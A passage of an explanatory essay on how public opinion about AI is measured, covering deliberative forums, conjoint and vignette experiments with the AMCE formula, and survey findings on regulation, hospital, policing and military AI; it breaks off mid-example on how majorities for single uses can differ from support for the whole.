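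But a briefing is also an emphasis frame, because someone has to choose its facts and arguments. In the Maryland survey, respondents saw the comparison with new drugs before any of the debates, and every debate opened with an argument for regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that experts from each side reviewed the content. Meta's forum had an advisory committee for the same purpose. Such reviews should catch unfair arguments, but they can't show that another fair briefing would have led to the same verdict.

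Forums that AI companies help to run naturally attract suspicion that the organisers steer opinion, especially when participants become more positive about AI. However, the most striking shift in opinion at Meta's 2023 forum was against chatbots using people's conversations without telling them. A company would be unlikely to encourage that shift, so any attempt to steer opinion seems to have failed on that question.

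Participants may also adopt the group's view because its arguments are good, or because disagreeing with strangers is unpleasant. In research for the Norwegian project summarized on fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, people were more willing to attend discussion events if they didn't have to reveal their attitudes publicly. This suggests that some people expect pressure, and that those most sensitive to it may not attend.

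The final percentages also depend on who takes part. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's 2023 forum participated. In Norway, the organisers drew 24,001 names at random and recruited 207 people, 61% of whom had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), 1,850 Germans read about deliberation run by humans or by AI. They were less willing to join the AI version, especially if they saw more risk in AI, so a forum with an AI moderator may lose some of the people most worried about AI. A control group drawn from the same volunteers doesn't correct for these differences in who takes part.

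### Designs that could tell them apart

A control group that only answers surveys rules out news events and the effect of being asked twice. It can't separate the briefing from the experts or the discussion, because participants get all of them together. Surveying people between stages helps. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors in 2017, which surveyed its panel before any information, after the study materials, and again after a three-day session. If most of the change comes before anyone has met, group pressure can't be the cause. (The paper also tried to replace the panel with AI agents built from its members' records, and the agents reproduced neither the starting opinions nor the changes.)

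*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests what private reflection adds to group discussion. In the study, 391 groups of three each discussed one of three policies, including police use of live facial recognition, after participants had either reflected on the issue or watched an irrelevant video. The study can't measure the effect of the briefing, because participants first gave their opinions after reading it.

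To test the organisers' influence, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to briefings written by different teams, for example one led by a company and one by its critics, with both required to be accurate and balanced. If the two groups reached similar opinions, learning would be a better explanation than the organisers' influence. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, a 2024 AIPI poll on a California AI safety bill, used a simpler precaution. AIPI, which favours regulation, designed the questions with an economist who opposed the bill. This makes the wording harder to dismiss, but it still produces only one version of the questions.

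The Norwegian organisers assigned people to discussion groups at random, which makes group influence easier to study. If participants' final opinions depended heavily on their group, the other members would have mattered more than the shared briefing. But a group with more skeptics also hears more skeptical arguments, so its members may have been persuaded rather than just polite. A private survey some weeks later would help distinguish the two, because opinions held out of politeness should fade faster than opinions based on new knowledge. Neither the Norwegian poll nor Meta's 2023 forum included one.

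### Many uses at once

Fishkin's second criticism of ordinary polls was that people may not see how their judgements bear on one another. A day of discussion seems a good opportunity to correct this, but the Norwegian participants judged refugee placement, parole and sick leave separately, and Meta's participants rated 36 proposals one by one. Participants in the Maryland survey likewise judged each proposal but not the package as a whole.

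Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that comes closest to testing how people judge several uses of AI together after discussion. The 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups for both, discussed a single Colorado law covering AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. A person could support that law as a safeguard in each setting and still object to having software make decisions in all three. To detect this, the organisers would have had to ask participants whether they would accept a state in which AI screened job applicants, insurance claims and tenants at the same time.

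## How do vignette and conjoint experiments work, and what can they not show?

Vignette and conjoint experiments can show which features of a system affect people's opinions of it, because researchers vary those features at random. If people give only an overall opinion of software that places refugees, researchers can't tell whether their opinion depended on, for example, who runs the software or whether an official checks its decisions. Langer and colleagues changed only the name of the software in their story about a worker, so any difference between the groups' ratings had to come from the name or from chance.

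Vignettes can read like real situations, but each person usually judges only one, so every added detail splits the sample into smaller groups. A third detail with two versions would have cut Langer and colleagues' already small groups to about 22 people each. Researchers often avoid this by changing several details at once, but then they can't tell which one mattered. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) describe an immigration study that swapped a Russian immigrant for a Mexican one by changing his face, name and country together. An AI study that compared a hospital's diagnostic program with an insurance company's would have the same problem, because the insurer also suggests a different motive.

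Conjoint experiments avoid this by varying every feature separately, and they need fewer people because each person judges many profiles. Market researchers developed the method in the early 1970s to find out what buyers want. About 14,000 surveys a year now use it, according to *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026).

### Building a conjoint

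In July 2012 Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto ran a conjoint experiment on American presidential candidates. They described each candidate by eight features, such as age, religion and military service, each with either two or six possible values. A computer picked the value of each feature at random, so there were 186,624 possible candidates. Each of 311 people saw six pairs of candidates side by side. For every pair, they chose the candidate they preferred, then rated both from 1 ("never support") to 7 ("always support").

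People judged only 3,466 profiles, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but the method doesn't need them all. Roughly half of the profiles had served in the military. Because the computer assigned service at random, those candidates had on average the same ages, religions and incomes as the rest. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is therefore an estimate of the effect of military service, which was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same profiles also gave the effects of the other seven features. (Since each person answered several times, the margin of error has to allow for answers from the same person resembling each other.)

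Some random combinations make no sense. In a second experiment, on which immigrants to admit, the team excluded doctors with less than two years of college. The doctors therefore had more education than the janitors on average, so a simple comparison of the two jobs would include the effect of education. The solution is to compare jobs within each level of education and average the results.

The analysis also assumes that people would judge a pair the same way whichever pairs they had seen before, and whichever profile was on the left. Researchers can check this, for example by comparing rounds. In the immigration study, needing an interpreter lowered an immigrant's chance of selection by 16 percentage points overall, and by 13 to 19 points in each of the five rounds.

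*Governing Artificial Intelligence* followed the same steps with three features of two values each, which makes eight possible proposals for regulating AI. Its 14,239 respondents in seven countries also chose between two proposals and rated each one. The ratings matter because a forced choice can't show that someone dislikes both options. Even if people hated all eight proposals, they would have to pick one from each pair, so the average proposal would still be chosen half the time.

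### Marginal means and the AMCE

Researchers mostly report two quantities. Let Y(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who approve of a profile that has value *a* of the feature of interest and combination *b* of everything else. Let *p*(*b*) be the proportion of profiles with that combination. The marginal mean is the average approval of all profiles with value *a*:

marginal mean of *a* = sum over all *b* of *p*(*b*) × Y(*a*, *b*)

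The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in approval when that one feature switches from *a*′ to *a* and everything else stays the same:

AMCE = sum over all *b* of *p*(*b*) × [Y(*a*, *b*) − Y(*a*′, *b*)]

If the computer draws the feature independently of the others, the AMCE is the marginal mean of *a* minus the marginal mean of *a*′. In a paired choice, Y is the share of people who choose the profile, and *b* also includes the features of the other profile.

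Suppose a survey describes AI systems that differ only in whether a person reviews the decisions and whether the operator is public or private. With review, 70% approve of the publicly run system and 60% of the privately run one. Without review, 50% approve of the public system and 10% of the private one.

| | Public operator | Private operator | Average if half are private | Average if 90% are private |
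|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human review | 70% | 60% | 65% | 61% |
| Without human review | 50% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Effect of review | +20 points | +50 points | +35 points | +47 points |

The last two columns give the marginal means, with the AMCE of human review in the bottom row. Two teams could run this survey on the same public in the same week without error and still report effects of 35 and 47 points. Neither figure is the effect for any actual system, because review adds 20 points when the operator is public and 50 when it is private.

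The same averaging happens in vignette experiments. If a researcher gave each of these four descriptions to a separate group, then merged the public and private groups to report one effect of review, that effect would be an AMCE, even if the researcher didn't call it one.

### Which mix of systems?

The mix of systems can also change which feature seems to matter most. If half the systems have public operators and half have review, the AMCE is 35 points for review and 25 for a public operator. If 90% have public operators and 10% have review, the AMCE falls to 23 points for review and rises to 37 for a public operator. An advocate of either feature could therefore choose a mix that makes it seem more important.

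An average can also hide an effect. If review raised approval by 30 points for public operators and lowered it by 30 for private ones, its AMCE across an equal mix of the two would be zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns against concluding from an AMCE near zero that people don't care about a feature, and provides a test of whether the feature matters in any combination.

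Most studies draw every value equally often. Hainmueller and colleagues recommended this as the default and warned that a researcher could choose weights to get a desired result. But in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of conference slides, Imai (2020) cited work with de la Cuesta and Egami and told researchers not to use equal shares without justification. They propose matching the mix of values to the real world, either when the computer draws the profiles or by reweighting the answers afterwards.

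That works well for politicians, whose ages and professions are easy to look up. It's harder for AI, because the mix of systems in use is poorly known and nobody knows what it will be in five years. In a small design like the one above, researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the approval of all four versions. With eight features that isn't possible, but they can still report how much the effect of one feature depends on another. Here, review adds 50 points for private operators and 20 for public ones, an interaction of 30 points. Without interactions, the AMCE would be the same for every mix.

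### What most people want

An AMCE of 35 points for human review might seem to mean that most people want it. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this doesn't follow, and that the AMCE can even point the opposite way from the majority. Imai's slides reproduce their example of five voters and four candidates:

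- Three voters rank the male Republican first, then the female Republican, the male Democrat and the female Democrat.
- Two voters rank the female Democrat first, then the female Republican, the male Democrat and the male Republican.

Three of the five voters would choose a man over a woman of the same party. Yet being male has an AMCE of −1/15, so men are about 7 percentage points less likely to win. Each of those three voters ranks men one place above women on average, while each of the other two ranks women two places above men. The two voters' stronger preference outweighs the three voters' weaker one, by four places to three.

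The same could happen with AI. Suppose three people in five care mainly about who runs a system and mildly prefer fast decisions without human review. The other two want review no matter who runs it. A conjoint could then show that review raises support, even though most people prefer no review.

Imai said that Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defended the average marginal component effect (AMCE) as the average difference a feature makes to a candidate's share of the vote. He thought the two sides agreed on what the AMCE is and differed only on whether it is useful for studying elections. It makes sense to count strong preferences more heavily, because nearly everyone might prefer a benefits website with larger buttons, but almost nobody would change their view of automated benefit decisions because of them. Counting how many people prefer each feature would put the buttons near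 the top of the list, while the AMCE would put them near zero.

The right measure depends on the claim. An agency that wants to know how much approval it would gain by adding human review needs the AMCE. A minister who says that most people want human review needs to know how many do, which can't be read from the AMCE. In the worked example, approval of public systems rises from 50% to 70% with review. This could mean that 20% of people approve only with review and nobody approves only without it, or that 50% approve only with review and 30% only without it. Abramson and colleagues show how to calculate limits on the share of people who prefer a feature, which at least shows when a claim about a majority is justified.

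### Answers that change within minutes

In Converse's panel, about 65% of people took the same side on a question two years apart. In conjoints, about 75% make the same choice when they see the same pair of profiles twice within minutes. Clayton and colleagues found this by repeating eight published conjoint studies with new American samples. Each person judged five pairs and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. Depending on the study, between 73% and 81% chose the same profile both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing the repetition.

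The conjoint task itself is probably the main reason people's choices are inconsistent. In another survey by the same researchers, people answered a conjoint and ordinary questions about their party and policy views, then did so again a week later. They gave the same answer to the ordinary questions 87% to 97% of the time, and made the same conjoint choice 79.5% of the time. The conjoint choices were no less consistent than in studies that repeated a pair within minutes, so changes of mind over the week can't explain much of the inconsistency. But Americans have argued about party and the size of government for decades, and ordinary questions about AI may well get less consistent answers.

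Inconsistency has a predictable effect on the results. Suppose every answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If respondents give the same answer to a repeated question 75% of the time, the response error rate τ is about 15%. These errors pull every marginal mean toward 50% and shrink every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by a factor of 1 − 2τ, here about 0.71. A true effect of 35 points would be measured as about 25. Clayton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed AMCE by 1 − 2τ, and they recommend adding one repeated pair of profiles to each survey to estimate τ.

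For the whole sample, the correction makes effects larger and never reverses them, so uncorrected studies tend to understate them. But the correction can reverse comparisons between groups. Suppose human review adds 20 points among people who know a lot about AI and 16 among people who know little, and that the first group repeats its choices 90% of the time and the second 70%. The corrected effects are 22 and 25 points, so the group that seemed to care less about review cares more.

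The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer by mistake, which revives the old dispute between Converse and Achen. Agreement on the repeated pair would also be 75% if half the public had firm preferences and the other half flipped coins. If review added 40 points among people with firm preferences, the survey would show 20 and the correction would raise this to 28, which is too low for the first group and meaningless for the second. A single repeated pair isn't enough to distinguish this public from one in which everyone makes mistakes at the same rate.

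### Choices on paper and real choices

People might also choose differently in a survey than they would when something depends on their choice. Researchers can rarely check this, but they could in Switzerland, where, according to MIT News, voters used to decide whether certain immigrants could become citizens. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared the effects of immigrants' characteristics in those votes with their effects in several kinds of survey experiment. The paired conjoint came closest, with estimates that were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

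This is impressive, especially since the surveys took place years after the votes. But it tests effects, not overall approval. A conjoint could correctly find that human review adds 20 points to approval while still overstating how many people would accept the system overall. The Swiss survey task was also very similar to the real one, because voters had been asked to say yes or no to individual applicants. Citizens almost never vote on a single AI system. They use it, avoid it, complain about it, or consider it among many other issues when they choose a party. The Swiss result is a good reason to trust a conjoint to forecast a referendum on facial recognition, but a weaker reason to trust it to forecast who will mind walking past the cameras.

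### One system at a time

The AMCE doesn't account for the other AI systems already running in the respondent's country, because *b* in its formula covers only the other features of a profile and of its rival. People presumably picture the world as it is when they answer, and the survey doesn't vary those conditions. Better weights, a repeated pair and a check against real votes don't solve this problem.

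Suppose ten government agencies each adopt the best version from the worked example, which is publicly run, has human review, and is approved of by 70% of people. Some of those people would accept all ten systems, while others would accept any one of them but object to living under ten. Both groups would give the same answers to every survey question, so the results would be identical whether 70% or 5% of people approved of the ten together.

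Asking people about more profiles doesn't help, because the two profiles in a pair are alternatives. Someone who has judged six pairs has considered twelve systems without imagining any two of them in use at once. If the first eleven made that person uneasy about the twelfth, the standard analysis would treat the unease as a violation of its assumptions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked about rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in separate blocks, and shuffled the blocks so that their order wouldn't distort the results. This works for learning what people want in each area, but it can't show whether they would accept AI in all three at once.

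The exception is a design in which each profile is a package of measures. In *The Politics of Trade-Offs*, Häusermann, Kurer and Traber (2019) had Swiss citizens choose between packages of pension reforms, some of which paired cuts with improvements for particular groups, such as people on low incomes. About 60% of respondents said lower pensions were unacceptable. Yet packages that combined cuts with compensation won more support than packages with little or no compensation, even among people who saw no great need for reform. A package can therefore gain support even if it includes a measure that most people reject on its own.

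The worry about AI is the reverse, that people accept each part but reject the package. A conjoint could detect this only if it randomly varied the number or mix of systems already in force and researchers examined how that feature interacts with the others. The AMCE of adding one more system would average over settings with two systems and settings with fifty, much as it averaged over public and private operators in the worked example.

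## Which features of an AI use make people accept or reject it?

The same concerns recur in experiments on rules for AI and on particular uses of it. People want protection from harm and some visible benefit, they care who runs the system, and they want a human in charge when a mistake could kill someone. The importance of each concern varies considerably between countries and between uses, and some things that worry specialists seem to make no difference to public support.

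### Safety against innovation

The largest of these experiments is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published in July 2026. In December 2025 they surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposed rules, three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

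The purpose of the rules mattered most. People chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when it aimed to strengthen safety than when it aimed to strengthen innovation. They chose rules written by governments 2.9 points more often than rules written by technology firms, and international rules 2.9 points more often than national ones. (These are AMCEs, so they average over the other features and over the rival proposal.)

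The design understates the gap between safety and innovation, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal favored safety and the other innovation, about 61% of choices went to safety. The same calculation gives governments and international rules just under 53% each, which is barely a preference. Careless answers would have shrunk all three effects further. If people were as inconsistent as in the studies that Clayton and colleagues repeated, the underlying gap between safety and innovation would be about 18 points.

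People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and the average ratings differed little. The least popular combination (national rules, written by firms, to promote innovation) averaged about 4.5, and the most popular (international rules, written by governments, to protect people) averaged about 4.8. Both are above the midpoint of 4. Campaigners and industry groups could therefore both cite these results truthfully, because people prefer safety to innovation when they have to choose but on average still support rules that promote innovation.

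The labels may explain part of the safety gap. One option would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and the other would strengthen "technological innovation in AI", so only the first mentions people. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by describing concrete benefits, such as economic growth, before each set of choices. An innovation option that named who would benefit, such as better-paid workers, might still have done better against the safety option.

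### Where the pattern breaks down

The table gives the gap in percentage points for each country, with "ns" where it is not statistically significant. A minus sign means people leaned the other way.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |
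| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (ns) | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (ns) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, yet they showed almost no preference for safety over innovation. Wanting AI regulated is evidently a separate opinion from wanting safety to come first. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to say in an online survey that they preferred firms or international bodies to their own government, though these data can't show how many.

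The Indian result is less reliable than it looks. Only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so the survey company corrected for this by counting some respondents up to 17 times. Without these weights, the preference for safety is significant in both India and China.

The area of use mattered less than the country. The safety gap was 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. People had no clear preference about whether governments or firms wrote the workplace rules, but they preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. International rules were most popular for warfare, where one country's restraint does little if its rivals don't follow.

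Within countries, left-right ideology made little difference. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally leaned more strongly toward safety. Lundgren and Tallberg say this extends earlier cross-national research, including Ehret's 2022 comparative study, in which attitudes toward regulating AI depended on the consequences people expected. They also compared 1,632 people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points larger. Officials and legislators mostly resemble the first group, so their sense of what is reasonable may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

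Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. The American figures support that conclusion strongly on innovation, weakly on self-regulation and not at all on national rules.

### Accuracy in a German hospital

None of those proposals let people object to the police or the army using a particular system. To study such objections, researchers describe specific systems. For *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues told 3,030 people in Germany about a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors. Between December 2023 and February 2024, each person judged one case of diagnosis and one of treatment planning. The researchers randomly varied four details, which made 54 versions of each case, and about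 56 people saw each version.

Kühne and colleagues recorded answers on a scale from 1 (fully in favor) to 7 (complete rejection). The figures below are for diagnosis and reverse that scale, so higher numbers mean more support.

| Change in the description | Effect on support, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is wrong less often than doctors, not equally often | +0.70 |
| The AI is wrong more often than doctors, not equally often | −0.78 |
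| Doctors can't trace its decisions and nobody monitors it, instead of full tracing and constant monitoring | −0.86 |
| It decides alone and informs patients itself, instead of working with doctors who decide | −0.41 |
| It doubles costs over ten years, instead of leaving them the same | −0.47 |
| It halves costs over ten years, instead of leaving them the same | No significant effect |

Average support was 3.7 out of 7, which is slightly negative. That average depends heavily on the mix of versions described. A third of the systems made more mistakes than doctors, and no hospital would knowingly buy one of those. If the effects simply add up, the best version would score about 5.2 and the worst about 1.9, so the same Germans could appear fairly supportive or strongly opposed depending on which version a poll described.

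Accuracy accounted for up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, tracing and monitoring for up to 4%, and cost and independence for 1.5% or less each. These shares depend on the range of versions tested. Accuracy ranged from worse than doctors to better than doctors, and a narrower range would have made it look less important. Tracing and monitoring always changed together, so the experiment can't show whether people objected because nobody understood the system or because nobody checked it.

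Higher costs made people less favorable toward AI in health care, but lower costs did not make them more favorable. Promising that AI will save the health system money may therefore do little to win over patients. Perhaps people suspected that they would never see the savings, or that a cheaper diagnosis would be worse.

Together, the four features accounted for less than 17% of the variation. People's answers for diagnosis and treatment were nearly the same on average, and the features changed support, perceived risk and expectations of personal care in much the same way. Kühne and colleagues conclude that their respondents had a general attitude toward AI in patient care and didn't distinguish much between applications.

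### A human in charge

People favor human control in almost every study, but how much it matters to them varies. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish conjoint study by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, in which about 1,000 people chose among three hypothetical hospitals that used AI. The most important feature was whether doctors remained ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. In Germany, an AI that decided alone lost only 0.41 points, about half as many as it lost for making more mistakes than doctors.

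The two results are compatible if people care more about who is responsible for a decision than about who makes it. The German vignettes didn't mention responsibility. Germans who had just read about the AI's error rate may also have seen less need for a doctor to check the AI.

The stakes of an AI use change how much human control matters to people, and the clearest evidence comes from military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate six military uses were. Three were non-lethal, such as analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The other three involved lethal force, the last being a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

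In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all. Removing the human from the decision reduced support more when the system could kill. But the autonomous lethal system averaged below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was largest in the European countries and smaller in China and Taiwan.

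This wasn't a randomized experiment, and the six uses differ in more than lethality and automation. For example, people may like evacuation routes for reasons unrelated to either. The autonomous system was also defensive, and an attacking version would probably have scored lower.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favorable than others to the autonomous lethal system, but their average support across the six military uses was about the same as everyone else's. The researchers calculated that average themselves, and nobody judged the six uses as a set. The objection was apparently quite specific, so supporters of a campaign against "killer robots" may not oppose AI that reads satellite images.

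The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for a hawkish view of military force. People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own army to have a dangerous technology because rival armies will have it. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may just think AI is powerful. In either case, a poll showing that people fear AI is weak evidence of whether they want their own army to have it.

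### Who operates the system, and on whom

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested whether it matters who operates an AI tool. The article appeared online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2025, but the fieldwork ran from November 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT. Each of 4,198 Americans read that either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was considering an AI tool, which would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for misconduct by officers. Half the descriptions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned possible errors and invasions of privacy.

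People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool (by 0.14 points) and to share their own data for it (by 0.12). About 42% strongly opposed giving the FBI tax money and personal data, compared with 35% for the sheriff. Much of this effect came from Republicans, who trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the two agencies about equally. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an agency being local from the effect of its sharing the respondent's party.

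The other two features had no clear effect on average. People supported a tool aimed at the public about as much as one aimed at police officers, and an agency's admission that it wasn't ready to use its tool had no significant effect on any outcome. The second result is worrying for anyone who wants to treat public approval as a check on government, because an agency can openly say it lacks the expertise without losing approval. Some respondents may not have read as far as the admission, or may have assumed that no agency is fully prepared for a new tool.

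Republicans preferred tools that predict crime to tools that review officers, while Democrats leaned the other way, a difference hidden in the overall average. Strong Democrats still supported both tools more than strong Republicans did, even though Democrats felt much cooler toward the police. The experiment took place at the end of 2021, before confidence in AI fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, so strong Republicans might well be the more supportive group if it were repeated now.

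Schiff and colleagues cite earlier research in which a system's transparency and actual performance mattered much less to the public than theorists had expected. The German hospital experiment suggests otherwise. The results might differ because the hospital information was more concrete, since "wrong more often than doctors" is easy to understand and gives people something to compare the machine with. Patients might also think about the quality of a diagnosis, whereas people who hear about police software think first about the police.

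### Using AI without trusting it

In 2023 Sarah Kreps and colleagues reported that people's willingness to use AI exceeded their trust in it. The two can differ because willingness to use a tool also depends on the alternatives. Someone may doubt a program that reads scans and still prefer it to waiting three months for a radiologist.

Later experiments suggest that the gap between trust and support depends on what people are asked to trust. In the American policing experiment, replacing the FBI with the sheriff raised trust by 0.27 points but support for the tool by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. In the German hospital experiment, support fell by 0.78 points and perceived safety by 0.81 when the AI made more mistakes than doctors. Accuracy makes a tool both safer and more useful, while a familiar sheriff makes abuse seem less likely but gives people no new reason to want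 software that predicts crime.

People's approval of a technology can also differ from their willingness to use it. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people about either five personal health tools or five systems that would take over a job. In answers about the health tools, 84% said the technology should be developed and 76% said they would use it. For the job-replacing systems, both figures were 59%. The least acceptable was an AI elementary school teacher, which 38% wanted developed and about 43% said they would use, a difference too small to rely on.

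Heavy use of an AI product doesn't prove that the public accepts it, although companies often argue that it does, because usage figures include reluctant users as well as satisfied customers. Some people use tools that they distrust or would rather nobody had built, and a worker whose employer has switched to an AI system may have little choice. Other people support tools that they wouldn't use themselves.

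### Benefit, and uses that seem wrong

Each of these experiments covers a handful of uses, while *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 100. Its 589 American participants each saw 12 uses. For each one, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking one's AI assistant politely.

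The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. So people can object to a use that looks safe and useful because it seems dishonest or unnatural.

The 91.4% probably overstates how well the qualities explain acceptance, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To reduce this effect, Eriksson and colleagues separately averaged the ratings of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it, then gave the two averages equal weight. A use could then no longer look risky just because more people disliked it. By this more cautious estimate, the qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is high.

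People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it agreed fairly well about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66). They disagreed mainly about which uses created a benefit, where the correlation was only 0.20. This fits Jungherr and colleagues' finding that belief in the benefits of AI was also the best predictor of support for military AI. If this pattern is general, warnings alone won't settle many arguments about AI, because people on the other side already accept most of the warnings.

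How much each quality mattered depended on whether the use was personal or organizational. Benefit had the strongest influence on whether people accepted personal uses, such as relationships with AI or help with decisions. Reduced accountability made no clear difference to acceptance of personal uses, but it significantly lowered acceptance of uses by organizations. This makes sense, because people who follow bad advice from a chatbot are mostly responsible for the result themselves, but someone who loses a benefit payment because of an algorithm needs an official to complain to.

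Mun and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements in their own words, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the explanations and checked its work against 100 answers that people had labeled. Some explanations weighed benefits, such as time saved, against drawbacks. Others appealed to a rule, such as the idea that it is simply wrong for a machine to do a certain job. People who rejected a use relied more on rules, and several thought that some roles require empathy, which they believed AI lacks. The hospital results suggest that accuracy can win over many patients, but a lower error rate would presumably matter little to people with such objections, such as a parent who believes that a teacher has to be human.

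### Are these answers random?

Such regular preferences show that not everyone answered at random. They are much weaker evidence about how many people did, because random answers cancel out in an average. If half the public guessed, the 12.5-point preference for safety would reflect a 25-point preference among the rest.

As a rough limit, at most about 40% of the answers about the 100 uses could have been random, assuming that guesses are spread about as widely as real ratings. About 37% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Two people's answers can agree for a reason only if neither of them is guessing. If 60% of answers were real and all of those agreed perfectly, differences between the uses would account for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the variation. The true share of random answers should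 be lower, since people who aren't guessing also disagree. But Eriksson and colleagues had already removed participants who failed attention checks or rushed, so the share in an ordinary poll could be higher.

Average ratings are much more stable than individual ratings. About 70 people rated each use. By the standard formula, the averages of two separate groups of that size would correlate at about 0.98, while the ratings of two individuals would correlate at only about 0.37. A politician can therefore rely on the public's ranking of AI uses, but not on any one voter's view of a particular use.

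The seven-country experiment found clear preferences despite noisy responses. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people chose whichever proposal appeared first 55.8% of the time. That 11.6-point lead over the second proposal is nearly as large as the gap between safety and innovation. Neither problem biased the main findings, because the computer shuffled the features between positions. Preferences were slightly stronger among the 61% who passed the check, as expected if inattentive people mostly add noise.

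Question order is a bigger problem for the finding that people prefer government to firms. That preference was 4.0 points stronger in the second area people judged than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average was only 2.9, the preference in the first area must have been roughly half a point. People may have needed practice with the task, or they may have formed the preference while answering. Zaller and Feldman's account would predict the latter, because each set of choices leaves people with more reasons in mind. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with order, so it is more likely to be an opinion people already held.

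Even a consistent answer doesn't prove that the respondent already had an opinion. Someone who has never thought about AI in policing may choose the proposal with "safety" in it, much as people judged the Monetary Control Act by its name. The German respondents' similar answers on diagnosis and treatment, and the strong link between general optimism about AI and support for military uses, suggest that many people start with a broad feeling and form more specific opinions during the survey.

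To find out, researchers would have to show the same people the same descriptions again some months later. None of these studies did so, but Kühne and colleagues easily could, because they drew their respondents from a standing German panel that runs four short surveys a year.

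## How can people approve every part and reject the whole?

A set of AI uses can be unpopular even though each use in it is popular, and this can happen in four ways. Different people can make up the majority for each use. A person's view of one use can depend on which others are already in place. The risks can add up to a total that questions about single uses don't cover. And people can judge the same use differently when they see it next to others. Only the last of these requires anyone's opinions to be unstable.

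### Majorities made of different people

Suppose three people judge three uses of AI.

| | Finding benefit fraud | Facial recognition by police | Marking school exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes |

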